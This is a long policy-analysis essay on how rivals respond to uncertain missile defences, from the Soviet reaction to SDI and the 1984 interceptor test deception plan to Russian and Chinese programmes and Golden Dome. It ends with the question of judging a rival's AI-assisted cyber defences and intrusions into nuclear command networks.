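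A few projects reached flight tests. The glider from one missile project, Albatros, flew twice in 1990, and the Naryad-V anti-satellite interceptor flew once. The Soviet Union put another anti-satellite system, IS-MU, into service in April 1991, when there were no SDI battle stations for it to attack. The Foreign Ministry had tried to cancel IS-MU to strengthen its negotiating position, but the industry argued that the system would be a useful bargaining chip. Russia retired IS-MU in August 1993.

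### How Moscow stopped insisting on limits

In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped linking an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. When Reagan said there that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead, adding that he thought it was a waste of money and would not work.

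Podvig attributes this change largely to confidence in the countermeasures. The dates only loosely fit this explanation, because Gorbachev separated the two issues months before the leadership approved the countermeasure programmes. But some of the projects had begun by 1984, and in January 1987 Soviet officials were already analysing what forces they would need if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty after both sides had halved their arsenals. Gorbachev may not have studied such analyses closely. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok reports that a minister recalled Gorbachev showing no interest in the technical details at a 1987 meeting about the response to SDI.

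Another explanation is that the change in Soviet policy was due to Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In February 1987, newly released from internal exile, Sakharov publicly criticised the policy of making arms cuts depend on SDI. Westwick doubts that one speech could have changed Soviet policy, and adds that the change was incomplete, since Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to the talks on long-range weapons (START) until 1989. By then the United States had reduced its commitment to the programme and was turning from lasers to Brilliant Pebbles, which could not strike the ground. This suggests that Moscow relaxed partly because the threat had shrunk, and not only because its engineers had found ways to defeat it.

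### The interceptor tests of 1983 and 1984

Soviet planners might also have learned about American progress by watching tests, and for a time the Pentagon planned to mislead them. The Homing Overlay Experiment, an Army project that began before SDI, was meant to show that an interceptor could find a warhead in space with an infrared sensor and destroy it by collision. The Army fired targets from California towards the Kwajalein range in the Pacific and launched interceptors at them from Kwajalein. The first three attempts missed, and the fourth succeeded on 10 June 1984.

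In August 1993 The New York Times reported allegations that this success was rigged using a radio beacon on the target that guided the interceptor to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, four unnamed former Reagan administration officials described a campaign to deceive Moscow that also misled Congress. They claimed that the campaign helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering SDI.

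The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called, found that there had been a deception plan but no rigged hit. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) describes a plan to make near misses look like hits in order to influence what Soviet observers thought of American missile defence. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor found the target with its own sensor and collided with it. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history published in The Eagle, explains that the beacon helped ground crews track the target and that the interceptor carried no receiver for it.

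The investigators also found that the Army had made the target easier for an infrared sensor to detect. They thought this reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about the change or the deception plan. The hit was therefore good evidence that an interceptor could collide with a warhead it could detect, but weaker evidence that it could find a Soviet one.

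A rival that knows the owner might fake results should learn less from a successful test. Suppose it thinks a good interceptor hits in 80% of tests and a poor one in 20%. If the tests are honest, a hit quadruples the odds that the interceptor is good. If the owner disguises half its misses as hits, a good interceptor will appear to hit 90% of the time and a poor one 60%, so an apparent hit raises the odds by only half. The rival still learns as much from a visible miss, unless the owner might also stage failures to hide a strong defence.

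But a rival that plans for the worst will prepare for the possibility that a suspicious hit was real. Deception can therefore provoke a buildup even if the rival suspects it. The owner may also deceive itself if the false results reach its own legislators and commanders.

There is little sign that any of this happened to the Soviet Union. The plan never produced a false hit, the expensive Soviet programmes had mostly begun before the tests, and in Podvig's account the tests played no role in the decisions.

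### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union, or delay disarmament?

Admirers of Reagan often say that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. Gorbachev did fear such a race. In a Politburo discussion on 8 October 1986, days before Reykjavik, he warned that "we will be finished" if the United States forced "a second arms race on us", according to a translation from Der Spiegel quoted in National Review. He was arguing for concessions on medium-range missiles, so fear of the cost of competition affected Soviet diplomacy.

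Fear of a future race does not show that SDI was already straining the economy. A historian quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2004) reports CIA estimates that Soviet military spending grew by 4.3% a year from 1985 to 1987, because of earlier decisions, while purchases of offensive strategic weapons grew by only 1.4% a year. In late 1984, the Kremlin had planned a much larger 45% increase in military spending. But History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* presents that plan as a reaction to the American nuclear buildup and missile deployments as a whole, and Soviet planners had barely begun to consider SDI at the time.

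Podvig finds no evidence that the response to SDI added substantially to the Soviet military burden. The most expensive projects had begun before SDI, most of the new ones never got past plans on paper, and those that did were among the cheapest. Figures for Soviet military spending are unreliable, so Podvig bases this conclusion mainly on which weapons the Soviet Union tested and deployed.

Podvig concludes that SDI made disarmament harder. Soviet leaders wanted deep cuts and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. In 1984 they made no significant new offers on offensive weapons to get the United States back to talks on space, as they probably would have if stopping SDI had been their main goal. American officials at the time, however, listed stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two principal arms control objectives, in an assessment published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United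 States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. The two views are compatible if Gorbachev wanted to stop SDI mainly because he thought large cuts would be unsafe while it continued.

SDI clearly delayed agreement, but how much it prevented is less certain. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, 14 months before he signed the INF Treaty. The more ambitious proposals might have failed even without SDI, because the American military opposed eliminating ballistic missiles. SDI may also have given Gorbachev another reason to want an agreement, although it made one harder to reach.

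### Why fear of SDI did not produce more warheads

Soviet designers planned against a very good defence. Their estimates assumed that interceptors and lasers together would stop 94% or 95% of the warheads on improved R-36M2 missiles, although the Velikhov commission had expected no prototype lasers for more than a decade. Relying on those missiles would have required a huge arsenal. The modular version would have done almost as well against interceptors and lasers as against interceptors alone, so Soviet planners did not need to know whether SDI would include lasers. Parnas had predicted that SDI would lead to both countermeasures and more nuclear weapons. It did lead to countermeasures, but the most promising one would have carried eight warheads instead of ten.

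The Soviet Union also had time to design a response and wait to see whether it was needed, whereas McNamara had wanted to buy countermeasures early. Soviet planners expected to have new missiles ready before SDI's lasers were, and the ABM Treaty was still an obstacle to deploying SDI.

The United States also did not fit the simple pattern, in which a country unsure of its defence keeps all its weapons. At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to eliminate ballistic missiles while SDI was still unproven. The Joint Chiefs warned that giving up the missiles would require large increases in conventional spending, and the proposal went no further.

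Soviet restraint depended on progress in the arms talks. Podvig believes that if the talks had failed, the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not SDI's technology worked. Soviet plans for that case included silos hardened against nearby nuclear explosions, new mobile missiles and as many as a hundred anti-satellite interceptors.

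## How have Russia and China responded to American missile defence since 2002?

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and deployed its first homeland interceptors two years later. Russia has since developed several weapons that go around missile defences, while China has roughly tripled its number of warheads since 2020. Both governments say that American defences endanger the nuclear balance. Neither has released planning papers like the ones that revealed the Soviet response to SDI, so the evidence that defences caused these programmes comes from speeches, timing and the design of the weapons.

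### 44 interceptors and two arsenals

The American defence is small. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer, 2021), a study for the Deep Cuts group, counted 44 homeland interceptors and projected up to 20 more by 2030. Until 2025, American governments described the interceptors as protection against North Korea and similar states.

Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). About 1,600 of them are on long-range missiles, or 36 for every American interceptor. The total has changed little in recent years. It was 4,489 in *Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) and 4,309 in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The rise since the 2025 estimate comes largely from a change in how the researchers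 estimate shorter-range weapons.

China started with a much smaller arsenal. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 620, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China's ICBMs can deliver a little over 400 warheads, about nine for each American interceptor.

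The Chinese figures are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and commercial satellite images have not shown crews loading missiles there on a large scale. American forecasts have erred in both directions. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 460 warheads by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported for 2020. But Schneider (2026) reports in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

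### Russian weapons that avoid interceptors

In 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev warned of a new arms race unless Russia and the United States agreed on the scale of American defences, and in 2016 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond with new offensive nuclear weapons. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) cites both warnings. In 2018 Putin announced several new weapons and explicitly justified them as ways to overcome American missile defence.

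One of them, Avangard, is a glider. A rocket carries it up, and it then steers through the upper atmosphere towards its target instead of following a predictable arc through space. The American homeland interceptors work only in space, so they cannot hit it while it glides. Soviet designers had already studied gliding warheads as a way to get past SDI, and the Albatros glider flew in 1990. Russia has deployed Avangard since 2019, but on only 12 missiles, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

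Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which should let it take very long routes around radars. On 26 October 2025 Putin announced a test in which, by the Russian account, it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) write that several earlier tests failed catastrophically and that deployment is probably several years away. On 29 October Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that steers itself over long distances.

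These weapons suit a planner who cannot tell how well a missile defence works, because even a perfect missile interceptor cannot stop a torpedo. The Soviet modular missile had a similar appeal.

Yet Russia did not need any of these new weapons to defeat 44 interceptors. If an American attack destroyed nine-tenths of the 1,600 warheads on Russia's long-range missiles, 160 would remain, and even if every interceptor hit a different one, 116 would get through. The new weapons make military sense mainly as a hedge against much larger defences in the future, which is how Baklitskiy and colleagues interpret them. Kristensen and colleagues likewise believe Russian leaders have long been convinced that American defences are a real future risk. They also list other motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation: parity with the United States, national prestige and the weakness of Russia's conventional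 forces.

When Russia's parliament approved New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, it said Russia could withdraw if American missile defence significantly weakened Russia's forces. Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, which suggests that it did not think this had happened.

The end of the ABM Treaty also affected Russia's older types of missile. After the American withdrawal, Russia abandoned START II, which had been signed in 1993 but had never entered into force. The agreement would have required Russia to give up all ICBMs with multiple warheads. Russia's 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs can now carry 1,092 warheads, more than three times as many as they could with one each. But the Russian military had already resisted START II because it wanted to keep some multiple-warhead missiles, so the American decision may only have settled an argument that the military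 was already winning.

Sarmat, the largest of the new missiles, is meant to replace the Soviet-era Voevoda, which carries ten warheads. Russia originally planned to introduce Sarmat in 2018. On 12 May 2026 the missile had its first known successful flight test in four years. Russia would eventually have had to replace its ageing missiles whatever the United States did about missile defence.

### China's silos and its orbital test

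In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. With 30 more for the older DF-5 missile, China has about 350 silos, which exceeds the number of silo-based ICBMs that Russia operates. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new desert silos.

The design of the silo fields suggests that China feared an attack on its missiles more than it feared interceptors. The fields lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and the silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at hundreds of separate targets. The Pentagon believes the silos hold missiles of the DF-31 family, which probably carry one warhead each. If China had mainly wanted to saturate a defence, it could have deployed fewer missiles with several warheads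 each.

China has also built missiles that can carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). One version of the DF-5 can carry up to five, and the newer DF-41 probably up to three. But MIRVs are useful for hitting more targets as well as for getting past defences, as the American programme showed in the 1960s.

The best evidence that China has reacted to missile defence is a test in July 2021. A rocket put a glider into a partial orbit, and the glider came close to its target after flying about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. This kind of weapon, called a fractional orbital bombardment system, could approach the United States from the south, away from the northern routes that the interceptors in Alaska mainly cover, and release its glider with little warning. A state that only wanted more warheads to reach their targets would have no reason to send them by a longer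 route. However, the weapon could also be used for a surprise attack, and China has not said why it wants such a weapon.

The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the new silos, let alone explained them. On 7 July 2026, the day after China fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China kept its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", according to Global Times' *Relevant countries do not need to overinterpret it* (2026). China has never said how large that minimum is. If it means enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, the minimum would rise as American defences improved, but also as American missiles became more accurate.

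### What Moscow and Beijing say about Golden Dome

*We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition* (Facini and Stewart, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Russia and China had both named the orbiting interceptors as one of the most alarming parts of Golden Dome. Mallory Stewart previously ran the State Department's arms control bureau.

Russian officials have since objected mostly to weapons in space. RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in August 2026 that Golden Dome included offensive strike capabilities. On 21 October Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official, told a United Nations committee that the United States would soon deploy weapons in orbit, and that the project would let it use or threaten force "in space, from space or against space". He also cited the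 US Air Force secretary's remarks about possessing an "orbital weapon", according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026).

This recalls Gorbachev's fear that SDI's lasers could strike the ground. An interceptor that can chase a missile might also be able to attack a satellite, even if it would fail against a large nuclear attack. Better tests of Golden Dome as a shield would not remove that objection, so only part of the Russian complaint is about whether the defence works.

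The two governments also have few opportunities to discuss it. In June 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow saw signs of American interest in discussing strategic stability but that no such talks were under way, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

Vorontsov's reported remarks do not mention AI, and little public Russian or Chinese writing names AI as the reason to fear American missile defence. The record since 2002 therefore shows how rivals respond to a missile defence that might improve, but not that they are already responding to AI.

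### Why American assurances carry little weight

The United States has repeatedly told Russia and China that its homeland defence is not aimed at them. The Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 missile defence reviews both said that the country relied on the threat of retaliation to deter large Russian or Chinese missile attacks. Sankaran argues that "technological creep" nevertheless made the equipment more capable than this policy required. Engineers, military services and contractors make one improvement after another, each with its own justification, and no senior official asks beforehand how the combined result will look to a rival.

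Sankaran's main example is the SM-3 IIA, a ship-launched interceptor designed to stop medium- and intermediate-range missiles. American officials had once ridiculed Russian worries that SM-3 interceptors might stop ICBMs. But after North Korea's missiles improved, Congress ordered a test against an ICBM target, and in November 2020 an SM-3 IIA hit one. The 2019 review had already suggested that ships with these interceptors could move into position to defend the United States in a crisis. Under plans published between 2021 and 2024, the Navy would have roughly 100 SM-3 IIAs by the end of the decade, not counting any it fired.

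American and Russian negotiators had tried to prevent this overlap in the 1990s. They agreed that defences against shorter-range missiles should use interceptors no faster than three kilometres a second, and should not be tested against targets faster than five kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The SM-3s that the United States later sent to Europe exceeded the speed limit for interceptors, and the 2020 test broke the rule on targets.

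Sensors have improved too. The Navy's new SPY-6 radar is nearly 100 times as sensitive as the one it replaces. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the new radar can track the same object from about 3.2 times as far away. Ships can also now fire using data from satellites and distant radars, which the Missile Defense Agency's former director said had increased the area they could defend sevenfold.

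In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled a plan to put several kill vehicles on one interceptor, saying that it was meant for a threat that might have come from Russia or China and that Iran and North Korea did not require it. The Pentagon revived the work in 2015, so a Russian planner reassured by the cancellation would have been wrong within six years. The work is now part of the Next Generation Interceptor.

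None of this gives the United States a working defence against Russia. Sankaran concedes that the 2020 test may have shown less than supporters said, and that the SPY-6 is poorly suited to telling warheads from decoys. Interceptors in Poland and Romania cannot reach most Russian ICBMs headed for the United States, although the same interceptors might be able to from ships near the American coast. His argument is about how quickly the United States could combine and expand the systems it has. AI software could speed this up in ways that a rival would find hard to observe.

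The evidence that Russian and Chinese planners think this way is mostly indirect. In 2019 and 2022 Putin and Xi Jinping jointly called for an end to the unrestricted development of missile defences, but public statements can be propaganda. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that Chinese leaders feared an American breakthrough in the effectiveness or scale of missile defence, although it disagreed with them. The order that founded Golden Dome then named "peer" adversaries, which gave both countries a better reason to distrust American assurances. Planners who had prepared for this change in American policy were right to expect it, even if the technology never works.

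### Did missile defence cause the buildups?

*Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy* (Ellis 2025), a paper for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argues that American missile defence did not cause China's nuclear buildup. Ellis reasons that the buildup is far out of proportion to a defence that the United States deliberately kept modest, so Beijing must have other motives. She thinks China wants nuclear weapons to coerce its neighbours and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. In her view, American restraint encouraged the buildup, and the United States should now build defences against China, including in space.

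Ellis is right that interceptors alone cannot explain the numbers. If China wants 50 warheads to land and the United States has 44 perfect interceptors, China needs 94 warheads, and it had more than twice that many in 2020. But this calculation assumes that every warhead survives until launch, and Baklitskiy and colleagues report that Russian and Chinese planners appear to fear a first strike with precise conventional weapons. The table shows how this fear combines with the fear of missile defence, using an invented goal of 50 warheads and assuming that each interceptor stops a different warhead. The last column adds 100 ship-based interceptors.

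| Share of warheads that survive a first strike | Warheads needed with no defence | With 44 interceptors | With 144 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 94 | 194 |
| 50% | 100 | 188 | 388 |
| 10% | 500 | 940 | 1,940 |

For each interceptor, a rival needs one extra warhead if all its warheads would survive a first strike, but ten if only one in ten would. A modest defence can therefore justify a large buildup if the rival already fears losing its missiles to such a strike. Precise conventional strike and missile defence each make the other more important, though they are often presented as competing explanations for buildups.

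The combined fear also gives a state reasons to protect its missiles rather than build more warheads. In the last row of the table, raising the surviving share from 10% to 20% would halve the number of warheads required. Dispersed silos serve this purpose, as do the early-warning satellites that the Pentagon believes China is launching so that it can fire its missiles before they are hit.

This answers the complaint about proportion, but it makes the missile defence explanation hard to disprove. A planner can justify almost any number of warheads by assuming a sufficiently good future defence and a sufficiently successful first strike. The timing of China's build-up is a better test. In 2020, 16 years after the first American interceptors entered service, China still had only about 200 warheads. It then added some 400 in four years, although the American defence did not change nearly as abruptly.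 The timing is also a problem for Ellis's claim about restraint, since the United States had been restrained throughout those 16 years.

China's nuclear buildup probably had causes besides American missile defence. Semafor reports that the nuclear policy specialist Tong Zhao attributes it largely to a belief in Beijing that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. That explains the speed of the expansion better than a response to interceptors does. But Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy, so his account too relies on limited evidence. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the silos had a single cause. The possible reasons they list include protection against a first strike, missile defence, the balance between mobile and silo-based missiles, improvements in Russian, Indian and American arsenals,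 and national prestige.

Bureaucratic interest is harder to assess. Soviet weapons designers used SDI to protect projects they already had, and Russian or Chinese designers may have done the same with later American defences. American intelligence found that corruption in China's missile forces had left some silos with faulty lids. This suggests that some people profited from the programme, but not that they persuaded the leadership to begin it.

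In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues more broadly that missile defences do not cause arms races, and that none followed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Peters also suspects that Russian and Chinese complaints are partly for show, because both countries are building missile defences themselves. Russia has 68 interceptors around Moscow and is modernising them. But a country can want its own defence and still fear another country's, as the United States did in the 1960s.

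Peters has a good case about the size of Russia's stockpile, which has stayed roughly level in recent years. But New START limited Russia's deployed long-range warheads from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, so the stockpile's steady size is weaker evidence than it looks. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could now increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% with warheads from storage. If it did, and its officials cited Golden Dome, the case that Russia is reacting to American missile defence would be stronger. So far the Russian government has indicated that it will keep to the old limits. Peters's argument also leaves out changes in the kinds of weapons that states build, where Russia's response is easiest to see.

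Facini and Stewart accept that many of the Russian and Chinese programmes began long before Golden Dome, but argue that it has made Moscow's old justification more believable. They also expect it to push both countries further towards cruise missiles, gliders and undersea weapons, which they say orbiting interceptors cannot stop. They overstate this for gliders like Avangard, because an orbiting interceptor might hit the rocket before it releases the glider. They are right about low-flying cruise missiles and torpedoes, and Golden Dome could succeed against ICBMs while the United States became more exposed to other weapons.

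There is no sign yet that Golden Dome has sped up China's production of warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the stockpile grew from about 600 in January 2025 to 620 a year later, a much slower rise than in the early 2020s. One year is too short to judge the effect of a programme whose orbiting interceptors are still in development, and if China decided in 2025 to build more warheads, it might not finish them until the 2030s.

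Americans who want stronger defences do not propose to rely on them. Ellis considers complete protection unrealistic, and Peters wants more nuclear weapons, and more kinds of them, alongside the new defences. This matches the prediction that a country with an uncertain defence will keep arming. But Peters's main reason is that the United States now faces two large nuclear rivals, and he would probably want those weapons even if the defence had passed every test.

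## Can a state know how good a rival's AI cyber defence is?

A satellite can photograph missile interceptors, but a computer network's defences are mostly software, and even their owner only partly knows them. However, hackers attack government networks every day, while nobody has ever fired a salvo of ICBMs at a missile defence. Both the owner and its rival therefore have far more evidence about cyber defences than about missile defences, but much of it is hard to interpret.

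### What the owner can count

AI can help defenders find flaws in software, notice intruders and respond to them. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On one test of flaw-finding, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

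Defenders have used machine learning to notice intruders for much longer. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) reports that antivirus programs once relied on lists of known threats, but that by 2018 up to 94% of malicious programs could change their own code and still do the same damage. AI can also help stop an attack in progress. Anthropic says Mythos helped a bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

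The owner of such a defence can count the flaws it finds and the flaws it fixes, and the two numbers can be very different. By 2 November 2026 Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger covered 7,349. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports and counted 5,276 distinct flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers and was still waiting for fixes. Only 217 had fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

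Human review is the main bottleneck. In October Anthropic said its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Many findings also turn out to be harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

The ledger also leaves out some successes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to judge how much safer those companies have become.

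An owner can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which suggests a total of 200. Together the teams have found 140, leaving about 60.

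This works only if the teams search independently. If both used the same AI model, they might have 76 flaws in common, and the same arithmetic would give an estimate of only about one remaining flaw, even if the program contained dozens the model could not recognise. Counting intruders is no easier, because a month without detections could mean either that nobody got in or that the defence missed the intruders.

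Owners can even be wrong about which defences are switched on. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, and that some of the issues were protections that had silently stopped working.

### A patch or a trap?

The rival learns about the same defence by trying to get in. It may have spent months gaining access to a network, meaning a working way in that it can use for spying or sabotage. That access can disappear overnight, and the rival learns little about the defence when it does. The owner may have discovered the way in, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that a routine software update can also close it by accident.

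Access that still works can be just as misleading. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that defenders can use deception too, such as "honeypots", decoy systems that attract intruders. A defender that discovers an intruder might also leave the way in open, to watch the intruder or feed it false information.

The more highly a rival rates an AI defence, the less it can trust the access it still has. Suppose the defence's owner has a 20% chance of discovering any given access within a year, and that it closes half of those it discovers and turns the other half into traps. After a year, 90% of the rival's accesses still work, and one in nine of those is a trap. If a better AI defence raises the chance of discovery to 80%, only 60% still work, and two-thirds of those are traps.

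### How a cautious rival might respond

The closest equivalent to building extra warheads would be for the rival to collect more ways in than it expects to need. Suppose it wants a 95% chance that at least one will still work when a war begins. It needs three if the defence finds and closes 30% of them, but 29 if the defence closes 90%. When neither government knows where in this range the defence falls, each plans for the error that would hurt it most, as with missiles. A cautious rival prepares 29 ways in, while a cautious owner assumes the defence will close only 30% of them and expects about 20 to survive.

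But a large stockpile of access is harder to hide than a small one. Even a defence that finds only 30% of intrusions would almost certainly discover at least one of the 29, and the owner would know that someone was preparing an attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy warned that keeping access to a nuclear command network for a long time risks detection and possible retaliation. The calculation also assumes that the owner finds each intrusion separately. A single update to a widely used program might cut off many at once, in which case the extra access would provide much less insurance than it appeared to.

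The rival might instead use its access before losing it. If the owner closes 5% of the rival's points of access each month, each has a slightly better than even chance of lasting a year. At 30% a month, the chance falls to about one in seventy. In peacetime the rival may accept such losses, because sabotage could start a conflict it does not want. In a crisis, when it expects to need the access soon, waiting looks riskier.

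Lohn thinks AI could raise or lower this pressure. Faster patching would shorten the time each access lasts, but attackers who could quickly gain new access would have less reason to prepare it in advance or use it early. The pressure should be greatest where patching speeds up but getting back in still takes months. This may be truer of isolated military networks than of ordinary office systems.

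The rival could also stop relying on cyberattack. It might jam communications, recruit insiders or plan to destroy command posts with conventional weapons. These alternatives would become more attractive if the owner disconnected its most important systems from the internet, which Lohn considers possible as AI reshapes networks. A successful cyber defence might then lead the rival to prepare for more violent attacks.

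### What states reveal and what they hide

An owner could relieve some of this doubt by explaining how good its defence is. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied when states reveal secret capabilities that may become useless once an adversary learns about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way into a computer network may not.

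*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they have other ways of doing the same thing and the adversary would struggle to counter it. They are likely to hide one that is unique and easy to counter. Both conditions can change. In the 1960s the United States kept quiet about its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines because it had few comparable sources of warning and expected the Soviet Union to find a countermeasure. By the 1980s American admirals were discussing such capabilities openly in Congress. Long explains in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the admirals had become confident that Soviet shipyards could not easily build quieter submarines.

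*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives CANOPY WING as an example of a capability worth hiding. According to East German intelligence, this was an American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Secrecy mattered because the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses the programme exploited fairly easily. By contrast, in 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had less reason to hide this capability because it had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures quickly.

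Long thinks revealing capabilities is most valuable during a long peacetime competition. In a war, a state will use them rather than reveal them. In a crisis, revealing one might make the adversary back down, but the adversary could then repair the weakness it exploits and return to the dispute two years later.

This reasoning suggests that the owner of a cyber defence will publish its repairs more readily than its detection methods. Once users have installed a patch, describing the old flaw does the owner little harm, whereas evidence of what the owner can detect would help intruders. But a rival cannot learn from a list of repairs how many flaws remain or how likely the owner is to detect its intrusions, so the evidence the owner can most safely share does little to reduce the rival's doubt.

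Green and Long also describe a way to show that something works without showing how. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective while misleading it about the technology. The owner of an AI cyber defence could announce that it had caught an intruder and lie about how. This might deter some attackers, but a suspicious rival would discount the announcement, just as it would discount a missile test that might be rigged.

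### Two states that both expect to win

Secrecy is most dangerous around nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the networks that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a state can display its nuclear missiles because seeing them does little to help an enemy stop them. But if the state proved that it could disable an enemy's command network with a cyberattack, the enemy would know what to repair.

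If one state has secretly gained the ability to block a rival's launch orders, it sees no need to back down in a crisis, because it expects to escape retaliation. The rival also stands firm, because it believes its missiles will fire. The first state cannot correct this belief without losing its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay draw on the theory that wars can start because the two sides disagree about who would win, and in this case secrecy preserves the disagreement.

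Their analysis depends on whether an attacker has really got into the network and on what the target finds:

| What the target finds | If nobody has got in | If an attacker has got in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | The risk of war rises |
| An intrusion it cannot repair | The attacker can bluff | The attacker can demand concessions |
| An intrusion it believes it has repaired | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

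In the middle row, the target might also launch its weapons because it fears losing the ability to use them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a pair such as the United States and North Korea especially dangerous, because the stronger state is likely to get in and the weaker one may not notice. They also acknowledge that learning of its weakness can have a calming effect on the target, which may then compromise.

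A good AI defence makes undetected intrusion less likely, but it can also leave the attacker overconfident. If the owner cuts off the attacker's access without the attacker noticing, the attacker may enter a crisis believing it can prevent retaliation when it no longer can. Both states would then again expect to do well. The attacker would be safer assuming it had lost access than trusting its last successful check.

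*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, found that overconfidence in cyber exploits encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. A secondary danger was that vulnerable players would automate their nuclear weapons or let subordinates launch them. Real leaders might be more careful than people playing a game, but they would have little experience to correct any overconfidence.

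### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Attackers have good reasons for doubt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a state cannot test an attack on its rival's real command networks, because the test might look like the start of a disarming strike. It would have to practise on a model. Winter-Levy noted that the model could be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded networks in the world.

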